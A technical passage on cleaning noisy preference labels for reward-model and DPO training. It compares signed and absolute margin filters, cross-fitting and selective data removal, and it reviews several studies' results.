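| Clear | 50,000 (95/5) | 50,000 (95/5) | 47,500 (100/0) |
| Leaning | 30,000 (75/25) | 30,000 (75/25) | 22,500 (100/0) |
| Toss-up | 20,000 (50/50) | none | 20,000 (50/50) |

Unlike the absolute filter, which removes only close calls, the signed filter removes pairs whose labels disagree with the model. It deletes 7,500 of the 30,000 leaning pairs, so a 75/25 split looks unanimous. The correct margin on the leaning pairs was 1.10, but with no opposing votes left, the loss keeps falling however large the margin grows. The new reward model will still rank the answers correctly, but it will be far too confident.

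Applying either filter to the test set also makes accuracy look better, even if the reward model hasn't changed. In the example, the accuracy ceiling rises from 80% to 87.5% with the absolute filter and to 88.9% with the signed one.

Scorers make mistakes, and a signed filter can carry those mistakes into the training data by deleting correct labels. In the cooked rice example, the label from the annotator who knew that two weeks was unsafe has a margin of −0.8. A signed filter deletes that label and keeps the one from the annotator who missed the danger. An absolute filter treats the two labels alike because their margins differ only in sign.

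An absolute filter has a different weakness in practice, since reward models often give large margins to pairs that people disagree about. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues found that models that predict a range of scores for each answer identified such pairs better, improving AUROC by 0.16. But they trained those models on several human judgments per pair, which the developer in the example doesn't have.

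*ResponseRank* (2025) uses agreement among annotators as a measure of preference strength. Agreement can be fairly high even when the recorded label is probably wrong, for example when three of four annotators oppose it. The paper therefore also tests a signed version, which multiplies agreement by −1 when the recorded choice goes against the average opinion.

### Cross-fitting

A model's score for a pair it trained on partly reflects the label it saw. If the model memorises a vote between two equally good responses, it may give that pair a signed margin of +2 when the correct value is zero, and both filters will then keep it. The same circularity arises with human votes. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests whether the preference strength stated by annotators in HelpSteer3 predicts the choice of a held-out annotator. Testing against the votes that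 had formed the label gave 100% agreement at every strength, which is uninformative because those votes determined the label.

Cross-fitting avoids this by scoring each pair only with models that didn't train on it. With 100,000 pairs, it works as follows.

1. Group together all pairs that share a prompt or an answer, including near-duplicates. Otherwise a model could memorise an answer from one pair and meet it again in another.

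2. Divide the groups at random into five parts, or folds, of about 20,000 pairs each.

3. Train a reward model on four folds. Start from a language model that hasn't trained on any of these preferences, and use a slice of the four folds to decide when to stop.

4. Compute signed margins for the pairs in the remaining fold.

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new models until every fold has been the one left out.

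6. Put the five models' margins on a common scale. For each model, find the number $T$ for which the predictions $\sigma(d/T)$ best fit the labels in the fold it scored, then divide its margins by $T$. Without this step, one overconfident model could fill both ends of the ranking with pairs from its own fold.

7. To get a mean and a spread, repeat the whole procedure with new random folds.

8. Collect five human votes on a few hundred pairs from across the range of scores, and check that agreement with the recorded label rises with the margin.

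Each model trains on 80% of the data, so one round takes about as much compute as four full training runs. Two rounds take less than the ten runs in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The scoring models can also be small. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a 125-million-parameter model selected training pairs for a model about ten times its size.

Logging each pair's margin during the first pass, just before the model trains on that pair, takes the least compute. The model hasn't seen the label at that point, as long as no related pairs appear earlier in the pass. Early pairs are scored by a barely trained model, but averaging over several runs in different orders would reduce that problem. Anyone who trains ten models on shuffled data, as Wang and colleagues did, could collect these scores with almost no extra compute.

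Two models can also filter each other's training data. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang and colleagues had each of two reward models choose, from every batch, the pairs the other would train on. This worked better than letting a model select its own pairs, which tends to reinforce its early mistakes. But a model may have already trained on the pairs it is judging in an earlier pass, so this isn't full cross-fitting.

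Cross-fitting is also a standard part of finding label errors in other fields. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) developed the method behind Cleanlab, and *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) suggests getting the predictions it needs through cross-validation, which uses the same kind of folds. Confident learning assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the correct label. Preference data breaks this assumption, because people choose the less popular answer far more often on leaning pairs than on clear ones.

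### Errors that every model shares

Cross-fitting removes only the errors that come from training on the pair itself. If annotators make the same mistake throughout the data, every fold contains it and all five models will learn it.

In the earlier example of dead links, 60% of votes went to the answer with the links, and a reward model fitted to those votes scored that answer 0.41 higher. Cross-fitted models would produce a similar gap, so the wrong labels would get a margin of about +0.41 and the right ones about −0.41. A signed filter would then delete the 40% of labels that were right, and all the remaining labels would favor the answer with dead links.

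*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports a manual review of 40,000 test pages from a dataset of scanned documents, which found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of them. Confident learning, using models that hadn't trained on those pages, estimated an error rate of 2.0% to 6.0% and caught less than a quarter of the wrong labels at its default settings. Flagging every page where the model disagreed with the label caught 24% to 38%, but about half or more of those flags were false alarms. The training pages may well contain the same kinds of error, which the models would have learned. Document categories differ from preferences, but finding few suspicious preference labels doesn't show that few are wrong.

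Outside models can help, since they may not have learned the mistakes in this dataset, but the developer has to check what data they were trained on. Zhang and colleagues tested two public reward models only on MultiPref because both had been trained on parts of HelpSteer2. Outside models also have their own biases.

A small set of labels the developer trusts is a better defence. Min and colleagues used one to calculate influence functions, which estimate how the loss on trusted pairs would change if a training pair counted slightly more. A training label is suspect if giving it more weight would raise that loss. They flipped some labels in a set of 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs to favour longer answers, then looked for the flipped labels using trusted pairs in which the better answer was short. The influence score reached an AUROC of 0.80, against about 0.6 for scores based on the reward model's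 confidence. It reached 0.71 for labels flipped to favour flattery and agreement.

The method also found errors in the original data. People judged 47 of the 100 most suspect labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. But they judged 38 of the suspect labels correct, so a developer should have people check the flagged pairs before deleting them.

Processing 100,000 pairs took about 11 hours. As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough to detect the planted errors, but the trusted pairs have to resemble the training data and show the bias being detected. When Min and colleagues took them from HelpSteer2 instead, the AUROC fell to 0.62, little better than that of the confidence scores.

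## Discarding the least confident pairs

Once every pair has a reliability score, a developer can delete the lowest-scoring pairs and retrain. Several teams report better reward models or policies after doing this, in one case by almost ten percentage points. But few of them checked whether their filter did better than deleting the same number of pairs at random. The share of data removed in their best results ranged from a tenth to more than half.

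### The procedure

1. Train a reward model on all the training pairs, or several models with cross-fitting.

2. Compute the margin of every pair, and decide whether to sort by signed or absolute margin.

3. Sort the pairs separately for each type of prompt, so that the cut doesn't change the mix of prompts.

4. Remove the lowest 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% to make four smaller training sets.

5. Train a new reward model on each set. Start from the original language model, because the scoring model has already learned from the deleted pairs.

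6. For each set, train another reward model on a random selection of the same size.

7. Compare all of these models with one trained on the full data, using several random seeds.

Step 6 matters because discarding pairs reduces the number of updates as well as changing the quality of the labels, and a model that was overfitting may improve just because training ends sooner. In the running example, a perfect absolute filter set to 20% removes all 20,000 toss-ups. A random cut of the same size removes about 4,000 toss-ups, 6,000 leaning pairs and 10,000 clear ones. If both cuts improve the model equally, choosing pairs by margin added no benefit.

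*Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) includes this control in a DPO experiment. It compares training on all pairs with training after removing 5% or 10% of them, either at random or by lowest implicit-reward margin. The experiment uses clean data and data with 20% or 40% of the labels mismatched.

### Keeping the widest margins on HH-RLHF

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, ran the whole procedure on HH-RLHF, including the random cuts. They trained an initial reward model on about 120,000 pairs and sorted the same pairs by absolute margin. They kept the pairs with the widest margins, between 40% and 90% of the total, and held the ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness pairs constant. They trained a new reward model on each subset and used it to train a policy by reinforcement learning. GPT-4 then compared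 each policy's answers to 512 test prompts with the answers HH-RLHF's annotators had chosen.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons the policy won. For each kind of cut, it shows only the best result, followed in brackets by the share of pairs kept. The last row comes from a version of the experiment that used DPO and its implicit reward.

| Base model | Before preference training | All pairs | Best random cut | Best margin cut |
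|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 44.14 | 64.84 | 61.52 (70%) | 69.92 (40%) |
| Llama-2-7B | 53.12 | 80.08 | 80.47 (40%) | 89.84 (60%) |
| Mistral-7B | 47.07 | 64.26 | 68.75 (60%) | 75.00 (50%) |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 53.12 | 66.82 | 62.21 (90%) | 73.63 (60%) |

These comparisons are noisy. In the Mistral row, training on a random subset beat training on the full data by 4.5 points, although the subset contained fewer pairs of the same kinds. Training on less data may have helped, but the gain could also be luck. With 512 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, and results also vary between training runs. Sampling error alone would typically put the best of six equally good models about 2.6 points above their average.

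The 5.1-point gain over the full data for OpenLLaMA is therefore weak evidence by itself. The comparison with the random cuts is fairer, because both columns report the best of six results. The margin cut beats the random cut by 8.4, 9.4, 6.3 and 11.4 points. Lin and colleagues also report that it did better at nearly every size in the reinforcement-learning experiments. These results make it likely that the filter improved the policies, at least as GPT-4 judged them.

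GPT-4 judged the policies, so its own preferences may have inflated the gain. To check the margins, the researchers had GPT-4 judge each of 512 training pairs 12 times. Among the 20% of pairs with the smallest margins, it gave the same verdict all 12 times on fewer than 40%. Among the 20% with the largest margins, it did so on more than half, and it agreed with 83% of the original labels. Keeping the pairs with the largest margins therefore also keeps labels that GPT-4 tends to support.

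The reward models' accuracy on 1,000 held-out pairs hardly changed, but their "calibrated accuracy", the average probability they assign to the recorded choice, rose. Despite its name, this measure can rise when a model becomes less well calibrated. Suppose a model ranks 70% of pairs correctly and every absolute margin is 1. Its calibrated accuracy is 59%. If every margin grows to 3, calibrated accuracy rises to 68%, although no ranking has changed. The log loss worsens from 0.61 to 0.95 because the model is now very confident about the 30% of pairs it gets wrong.

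The policies may have improved even if the reward model was no more accurate, because wider score differences change a policy more during training. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty for drifting from the reference model. If filtering only widened the spread of scores, a weaker penalty might have given the same gain without discarding any pairs. A developer can test this by rescaling the scores of both reward models to the same spread before training the policies.

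Lin and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping the pairs with the smallest margins, and the resulting reward models were less than 50% accurate. Random labels would give about 50%, so the small-margin pairs probably included many mislabelled ones. This could be because the model scored pairs it had trained on. When a model trains on a mislabelled pair, the rest of the data pushes the signed margin below zero while the pair's own label pushes it up, so the margin may end near zero. A filter on the absolute margin can then remove mislabelled pairs along with close calls, which it wouldn't do with a perfect scorer.

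### Testing the error formula

Lin and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to keep wide margins. Let $p$ be the share of people who prefer the chosen answer, $d$ the signed margin and $q = \sigma(d)$ the model's prediction. If a developer could ask everyone, the loss on the pair would be

$$-p \ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q).$$

With one label, training uses $-\ln q$ instead. The difference between the two losses simplifies to $(1-p)\,d$, so the mean squared error over the data set is

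$$\mathrm{E}\left[(1-p)^2 d^2\right].$$

The researchers then split this average into a product:

$$\left[\mathrm{Var}(p) + (1-\mathrm{E}[p])^2\right] \times \mathrm{E}[d^2].$$

The first factor shrinks when preferences are stronger on average and when they vary less between pairs. The paper therefore concludes that data with strong, consistent preferences is better.

The split is valid only if $(1-p)^2$ and $d^2$ are uncorrelated, as they would be if the model's predictions had nothing to do with people's preferences. But a reward model learns to make the two match, and the derivation itself sets $p$ equal to the model's prediction. In that case, $d$ is the log-odds of $p$, and the error on each pair is

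$$(1-p)^2 \left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2.$$

This is zero at an even split because the score difference is zero, so the loss is 0.69 whichever answer the annotator chose. It rises to 0.075 when 75% of people agree, peaks at about 0.078 near 78%, and falls to 0.022 at 95%.

In the running example, removing the toss-ups raises the average error from 0.033 to 0.042 because they contributed no error. The product formula instead gives a fall from 0.33 to 0.15, and its estimate before the cut is about ten times too large.

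The formula is also limited because it assumes that $p$ is at least 0.5 for every pair, which rules out mislabelled pairs. If the label can go either way, the expected squared error becomes $p(1-p)d^2$. This is still zero at $p = 0.5$, but it now peaks at about $p = 0.92$.

The theory therefore doesn't justify dropping toss-ups. A better argument is that they add the most noise to each gradient update without showing which answer is better. The experimental results don't depend on the formula.

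### Which errors a margin can catch

The type of noise determines whether a filter can find it. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested this with artificial noise. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. A 770-million-parameter language model wrote pairs of summaries and dialogue replies, which the researchers labelled in three ways:

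- **Random noise** flips a fixed share of the labels, regardless of the answers.
- **Stochastic noise** follows the Bradley-Terry model, so most wrong labels fall on close pairs.
- **Gaussian noise** adds a random error to each answer's true score before comparing them, which also reverses close pairs most often.

Researchers trained policies with DPO on noisy preference labels and measured how often the new policy beat the original policy on the true scores. At noise rates below 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points.

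The filter kept a pair only if the true reward model's confidence in its preferred answer exceeded a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half of the pairs and still improved the policies at every rate of stochastic and Gaussian noise, on both tasks. Filtering didn't help against random noise, since the share of wrong labels stayed the same at every threshold. A very high threshold, such as 0.99, made the policies worse with all three kinds of noise.

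The result for random noise applies only to absolute margins. Gao and colleagues note that a threshold of 0.5 removes nothing, which means their filter did not depend on whether the label matched the model's preference. With the true scores available, a signed filter could have found every flipped label, because each would have a negative margin.

The experiment also shows the best case for filtering, because it uses the true scores, which real developers don't have. They filter with a model trained on the noisy labels. In the running example, a threshold of 0.8 would leave exactly the 50,000 clear pairs if the scores were perfect, but with imperfect scores it would delete some of those pairs and keep some toss-ups.

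### Signed filters and flipped labels

Signed filters catch random flips in practice, even when the scoring model has trained on noisy data. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter reward models that selected each other's training pairs. The filter kept the pairs with the highest signed margins in every batch, and the share kept was one minus the estimated noise rate. The table shows accuracy with and without the filter after training on HH-RLHF, measured on the HH-RLHF test set and on RewardBench.

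| Labels flipped | HH-RLHF, standard | HH-RLHF, two models | RewardBench, standard | RewardBench, two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.05 | 72.39 | 66.53 | 77.63 |
| 20% | 66.47 | 70.43 | 65.78 | 76.19 |
| 40% | 59.99 | 61.12 | 64.42 | 74.36 |

Averaged over three training sets, accuracy rose by 4.4 points without added noise, 6.4 points with 20% of labels flipped and 4.8 points with 40%. GPT-4 also compared the policies' answers to helpfulness prompts with reference answers. The policy trained with the filtered reward model won 44% of these comparisons and lost 14%, while the one trained with the standard reward model won 32% and lost 25%.

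Deleting pairs accounts for only part of these gains. The method also presents easy pairs before hard ones, and performance fell when the researchers removed either this ordering or the second model. They compared their method with standard training and several modified losses, but not with discarding pairs at random. This omission matters most for the results without deliberately flipped labels, where the number of wrong labels is unknown.

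The same researchers also trained a reward model on only the half of HH-RLHF with the lowest, steadiest loss. The resulting policy beat one based on the full data, in line with the results of Lin and colleagues, but again the researchers did not include a random half for comparison.

Researchers working on simulated robots had already found that filters could work even when many labels were flipped. In *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a scripted teacher compared two short clips of a robot's behaviour and picked the one with the higher true reward, except for a share of deliberate mistakes. The algorithm drops labels whose probability under the reward model falls below a threshold that adapts during training. If the probability is below one in a thousand, it reverses the label instead.

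With 30% of labels wrong, the standard algorithm succeeded at pressing a button in 22.0% of attempts, and RIME in 80.0%. A method that only dropped the labels with the highest loss, up to 30% of all labels, succeeded in 74.1%. When Cheng and colleagues removed only the dropping step from RIME, its success rate fell to 35.1%. The effect is large, although results varied greatly between runs, with standard deviations of 14 to 28 points.

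In a small test of RIME with people, five students without robotics training gave 100 labels for teaching a simulated robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of these labels disagreed with an expert's reward function, but the robot trained with RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips. However, pairs of chatbot answers often lack the fairly clear standard of success that a backflip has.

### Looking at similar answers

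Another way to find a suspect label is to compare it with the labels of similar answers. Pan and colleagues' SelectiveRM does this with optimal transport, which matches one distribution to another with the smallest total discrepancy between matched points. SelectiveRM scores answers one at a time, so each label marks a single answer as good or bad.

First, a frozen language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers $z$. The method then calculates the cost of matching the label $r_i$ of one answer to the predicted reward $\hat r_j$ of another:

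$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j),$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction loss. A match is cheap if the answers are similar and the label fits the prediction. Ordinary optimal transport has to match everything, including wrong labels. SelectiveRM matches only a share $\kappa$ of the data at the lowest total cost, and trains on those matches. The other labels don't affect that update, but they can return later as the predictions change.

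Suppose many clear, accurate answers about food storage are labeled "good", and one similar answer is labeled "bad" by mistake. Matching the "bad" label to a similar answer incurs a high penalty because the model predicts a high reward for that answer, and so does matching it to a truly bad answer, because that answer's text differs from the mislabeled one. The solution with the lowest total penalty therefore leaves the label out.

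The same reasoning could lead to deleting a correct label. In the rice example, the friendly answer with the unsafe two-week limit may resemble many good answers, so the label from the annotator who spotted the danger would look wrong. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on correct labels being more consistent with similar answers than wrong labels are.

They flipped 20% of the training labels in three datasets and tested on unflipped labels. The table gives the mean squared error, where lower is better. The third column is for a version that can leave labels out but ignores how similar the answers are.

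| Dataset | Standard training | Dropping without similarity | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.065 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.109 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

Most of the improvement came from leaving out labels, and comparing with similar answers added a little more. The best of the 15 other methods came close, with errors of 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062.

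These experiments trained only a small network on top of frozen representations. The representations used for the table came from an existing reward model, which may already have separated good answers from bad ones. But Pan and colleagues found similar gains on PKU-SafeRLHF with representations from six other language models.

The policies improved less. On HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, the safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 for one 7-billion-parameter policy and from 0.953 to 0.965 for another. The best value of $\kappa$ was about one minus the share of flipped labels.

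### How often a filter deletes good labels

Artificial flips make filtering look easier than it is, because deleting a flipped label always improves the data. With natural labels, someone has to check what the filter removes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports how people judged pairs whose labels different reward models would keep or reverse. With two strong public reward models and their combination, people agreed with 69% to 71% of the labels kept and 57% to 60% of the labels reversed.

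A signed filter deletes the labels that the model would reverse, so if people's judgments in the check are correct, about four in ten of the labels deleted using those public models would have been right. The developers' own pair of models, trained on carefully curated data, did much better. People agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of its reversals. A developer whose only scorer is the stalled reward model should expect results closer to those of the public models, and should have people check about 100 deleted pairs before retraining.

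### Small cuts in DPO

Some developers remove only a small part of the data. In *RMO*, Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026) combined a signed filter with an absolute one for DPO. They trained a proxy model on all the pairs and compared its margins before and after training.

The first stage deletes a pair if its signed margin was negative before training and fell further during it. Training on a pair should raise its margin, so a fall suggests that the rest of the data outweighs the label. The first stage is therefore less vulnerable to self-scoring than a filter that uses only the final margin. The second stage randomly drops some of the remaining pairs with small absolute margins.

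The formula printed for the second stage gives pairs with small margins a high chance of being kept, which is the opposite of what the text describes. The sign is probably a misprint, but anyone who copies the formula would discard the pairs with wide margins.

Ru and colleagues trained four small language models on about 8,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. They filled each batch either at random or with pairs that had a wide range of margins. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. The table gives win rates adjusted for answer length.

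| Model | Random batches, all pairs | Random batches, 6% removed | Wide-range batches, all pairs | Wide-range batches, 6% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 54.0 | 56.1 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.0 | 53.7 | 53.8 | 54.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 57.1 | 59.1 | 59.2 | 60.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55.8 | 59.2 | 59.7 | 60.8 |

The filter added two to four points with random batches, but only zero to 1.6 with wide-range batches. Wide-range batches thus provided much of the filter's benefit without deleting any pairs. Each unadjusted win rate has an uncertainty of about 1.75 points, so no individual gain is convincing. The consistency of the gains is better evidence, as are gains of 1.6 and 1.9 points in tests with SimPO, a method similar to DPO that needs no reference model. The experiments had no control that removed 6% of pairs at random, though removing so few would probably have had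 little effect.

For the reward model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta also removed samples with similar responses and used the rest of its preference data. It dropped the margin term from the Llama 2 loss because the benefit diminished as the data grew. Meta's choice to filter doesn't show how much the filter helped. A developer who kept annotators' ratings of how strongly they preferred one response can try a similar cut without a scoring model, by dropping the pairs with the weakest preferences.

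### How much to cut

| Study | What the filter uses | Share removed where it worked well |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Absolute margin | 40% to 60% |
| Gao and colleagues | Absolute margin from true scores | More than 50% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Signed margin from a second model | 10% to 30% |
| Pan and colleagues | Label compared with similar answers | About the share of flipped labels |
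| Ru and colleagues | Change in signed margin, then absolute margin | 10% |

Part of the variation comes from the type of filter. An absolute filter tends to need to discard more data than a good signed filter, which can stop once it has removed the wrong labels. The absolute filter can only lower the error rate by removing close pairs as a group, including many with correct labels.

The size of the dataset matters too. Lin and colleagues could delete half of their 120,000 pairs, and earlier experiments had found that much of HH-RLHF is redundant. Ru and colleagues had only about 8,000 pairs, and their results declined once they removed more than 10%. The reported optimum is also imprecise, because the standard errors are about two points and the differences between keeping 40%, 50% and 60% in the three reinforcement-learning experiments may be due to chance.

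The rule of removing a share of labels equal to the noise rate comes mainly from experiments with artificial flips, where the noise rate is known and every flip is an error. The rule is risky with natural data. Following Cleanlab's estimate for HH-RLHF would mean deleting 39% of the labels, but people who checked 100 of the dataset's helpfulness pairs judged only 13 labels wrong.

A calculation with the running example shows why cutting can help at first and then do harm. Suppose that every pair tests the same cue, such as whether an answer is polite. At the start of training, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of the summed gradient is

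$$\frac{\left(\sum_i (p_i - \tfrac{1}{2})\right)^2}{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)},$$

where $p_i$ is the share choosing the more popular answer.

| Training set | Pairs | Squared signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100,000 | 69,000 |
| Random 80% | 80,000 | 55,000 |
| Without toss-ups | 80,000 | 112,500 |
| Clear pairs only | 50,000 | 213,000 |

Real pairs test different things, so a developer who follows this measure and keeps only the clear pairs can lose information about some preferences. The clear pairs might show that people prefer a correct answer to nonsense, while the leaning pairs show how they weigh completeness against brevity. Without the leaning pairs, the data would contain no evidence about that tradeoff, and adding more clear pairs would not replace it.

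Lin and colleagues give a similar explanation for the drop in performance they generally saw when keeping less than 60% of the pairs. They believe the remaining preferences were so consistent that the reward model learned an oversimplified version of them. This conflicts with their formula, in which more consistent data always reduces the error. For Mistral, keeping half of the pairs raised the average absolute margin from 1.33 to 2.13 and lowered its variance from 1.07 to 0.76. *RMO* also gives evidence against uniform margins. Using the same pairs, batches with a wide range of margins beat batches with a narrow range by 4.6 points on average.

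*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) gives the clearest example of discarding too many pairs. Its method scores answers against a list of requirements and discards pairs whose scores differ little. When the researchers discarded 20% or 40% of the pairs, the choice between using the overall score and the scores on single requirements made almost no difference. When they discarded the 90% with the smallest differences, performance fell sharply on both tests of instruction following. They concluded that training benefits from some of the harder pairs.

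For a dataset like the running example, a signed cut of 5% and an absolute cut of 10% are reasonable first trials. The double-labelled sample can help set an upper limit. If about 10% of pairs are mislabelled and 20% are toss-ups, a signed cut above 10% or an absolute cut above 20% must remove useful labels even with a perfect scorer. Cuts larger than the first trials are worth trying only while the filtered model beats a model trained after a random cut of the same size by more than the usual difference between seeds.

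## Telling hard pairs from wrong ones

A small or negative reward margin can mean that the label is wrong, that people disagree about which response is better, or that the label is right and the model hasn't yet learned the distinction behind it. Filtering by margin removes all three kinds of pair, including the correctly labeled ones the model needs to learn that distinction.

### Three reasons for a low margin

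Suppose a prompt asks when Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles. One answer is a polished paragraph that gives the year as 1918, and the other is a clumsy sentence with the correct year, 1919. An annotator looks up the date and chooses the clumsy answer. Other annotators may not have checked such details, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A reward model trained on those other annotators' choices could easily score the polished answer one point higher, giving the correct label a signed margin of −1.

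The same thing happens in mathematics, where the right answer is known. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) reports that a reward model's scores for correct and incorrect answers to school maths problems overlapped substantially. The model scored a non-trivial share of correct answers below wrong answers to the same problem.

Other negative margins do come from bad labels. *RE-PO* (2025) describes an UltraFeedback prompt that asked for only a single category number from 1 to 14. The chosen answer starts with the right number but continues with a long series of unrelated problems and explanations, many of them wrong. The method estimated a 0.037 probability that this label was correct.

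| Reason for the low margin | Effect of deleting the pair | Better treatment, if someone can identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Removes an error | Correct the label |
| Near-even split | Reduces noise, but loses evidence that the answers are close | Record the split |
| Correct label, distinction not yet learned | Removes evidence against the model's mistake | Keep the pair and collect more like it |

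### Selective DPO and model capacity

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that many low-margin pairs have correct labels but are too hard for the model. They first tested whether difficulty is a stable property of a pair. They ran DPO ten times on each of four language models, with different samples of the training data, and tracked 300 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback. For each pair, they recorded the step after which the implicit signed margin stayed above 0.4. The models learned the pairs in much the same order from run to run.

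To rank a whole dataset with less compute, they split it into random halves three times and trained a reference model on each half, for six models in total. They scored each pair with the three models that hadn't trained on it, which is a form of cross-fitting. The ranking by average loss correlated with the learning order at 0.92 to 0.93.

Selective DPO measures a pair's difficulty by its loss, $-\ln\sigma(\text{signed margin})$, so the "hardest" pairs are those with the lowest signed margins. The method is therefore essentially a signed filter. On UltraFeedback, it drops the hardest half and trains on the rest, from easiest to hardest. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, with length-adjusted rates in brackets.

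| Model | DPO on all pairs | DPO with suspect labels flipped | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 12.5 (15.1) | 13.1 (15.4) | 28.9 (27.1) |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.5 (18.2) | 15.9 (19.1) | 25.3 (24.9) |

Shuffling the easy half worked about as well as sorting it, so most of the gain came from leaving out the hard pairs.

A later comparison by Pang, Zhu and colleagues, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (2026), found less benefit from Selective DPO, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. For Llama-3-8B, the raw win rate rose from 16.8% with ordinary DPO to 30.4% with Selective DPO, but the length-adjusted rate fell slightly, from 9.4% to 8.9%. This suggests that longer answers explain part of the gain, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer responses. On a version of the model that already followed instructions well, the length-adjusted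 rate fell from 19.5% to 3.3%, a drop so large that it may reflect a failed training run.

To test whether the hard pairs were mislabelled, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40% in Argilla-7k, a dataset of about 7,000 pairs. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that wrong labels weren't the main cause.

The result rules out less than it seems to, because flipping a group of labels helps only if wrong labels outnumber correct ones. Suppose that in the hardest group, 30% of the labels are wrong, 30% are for toss-ups and 40% are correct. Flipping the group would leave more wrong labels than before, even though 12% of the whole dataset was mislabelled to begin with. Argilla-7k is also known for its high quality, so it probably contains few errors. The flips in the table are a better test, because they targeted labels that disagreed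 with the scores of ArmoRM, a public reward model. These flips helped very little, but ArmoRM may have missed many errors.

Results across model sizes are more direct evidence that some of the pairs were just hard. The researchers trained models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on Argilla-7k, sorted from easy to hard. They estimated that performance peaked with the easiest 64% of the data for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model. Model size doesn't change whether a label is wrong, so the larger models had probably learned distinctions that the 3B model couldn't. But they may also have been less affected by the same wrong labels. The estimates come from parabolas fitted to ArmoRM's scores, so the exact percentages matter less than the trend.

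Gao and colleagues also printed three pairs from each of three difficulty levels:

- **Easiest:** the rejected answers are full of giggling and baby talk, and the chosen ones are plain.
- **Around the 60th percentile:** the labels are correct but the tasks need skill, such as adding 62,944,725 to 438,869,736,559,012 or translating Japanese into Filipino.
- **Hardest:** some labels look wrong. One prompt asks for punctuation, and the chosen answer adds a long description of a ferry route. In another, a rambling "Oh my gosh!" answer beats a simple "Yes".

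Nine examples are too few to show how common each kind is, but they suggest that a cut at 50% removes many correct labels along with the bad ones at the far end.

On GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, Mistral-7B scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO, a drop that AlpacaEval results alone would not have shown. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. The researchers say the score fell because the filter had removed difficult maths examples and because the model often gave correct answers in a conversational style that the test didn't accept.

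### Large margins or small ones

Three other papers on choosing preference pairs give conflicting advice about which margins to keep.

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, keep pairs with large positive margins according to several scorers. They use an external reward model and the implicit reward of a small language model that they trained with DPO on 2,000 pairs from the dataset. They convert each margin into a probability that the label is right, then combine the probabilities:

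$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}.$$

Two scores of 0.9 give 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.5, so a pair ranks highly only if neither scorer strongly objects.

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) do the opposite and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit margins, as scored by a separate model already trained on preferences. They argue that these pairs are the most useful for training because the loss gradient shrinks as a positive margin grows.

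Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, want a large external margin and a small current one. If $r$ is the external reward model's score and $\hat r$ is the implicit reward of the policy before training, a pair's "alignment potential" is

$$M_{AP} = |r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}| - |\hat r_{\text{chosen}} - \hat r_{\text{rejected}}|.$$

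A high value means that the external model sees a clear winner and the policy doesn't yet.

An earlier version of the formula, $M_+$, used signed margins. Huang and colleagues explain the change with a pair for which the external model had wrongly preferred an incorrect answer, by 6.2. The policy favoured the correct answer by 5.5, so its signed margin was −5.5. The signed formula gives

$$M_+ = 6.2 - (-5.5) = 11.7,$$

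nearly seven times the dataset's average, which would have made this mislabelled pair a top choice for training. With absolute values, the result is

$$M_{AP} = 6.2 - 5.5 = 0.7,$$

below the average of about 1.3. When they selected the top 10% of pairs with each formula, GPT-4 agreed with the labels notably more often on the pairs chosen by $M_{AP}$.

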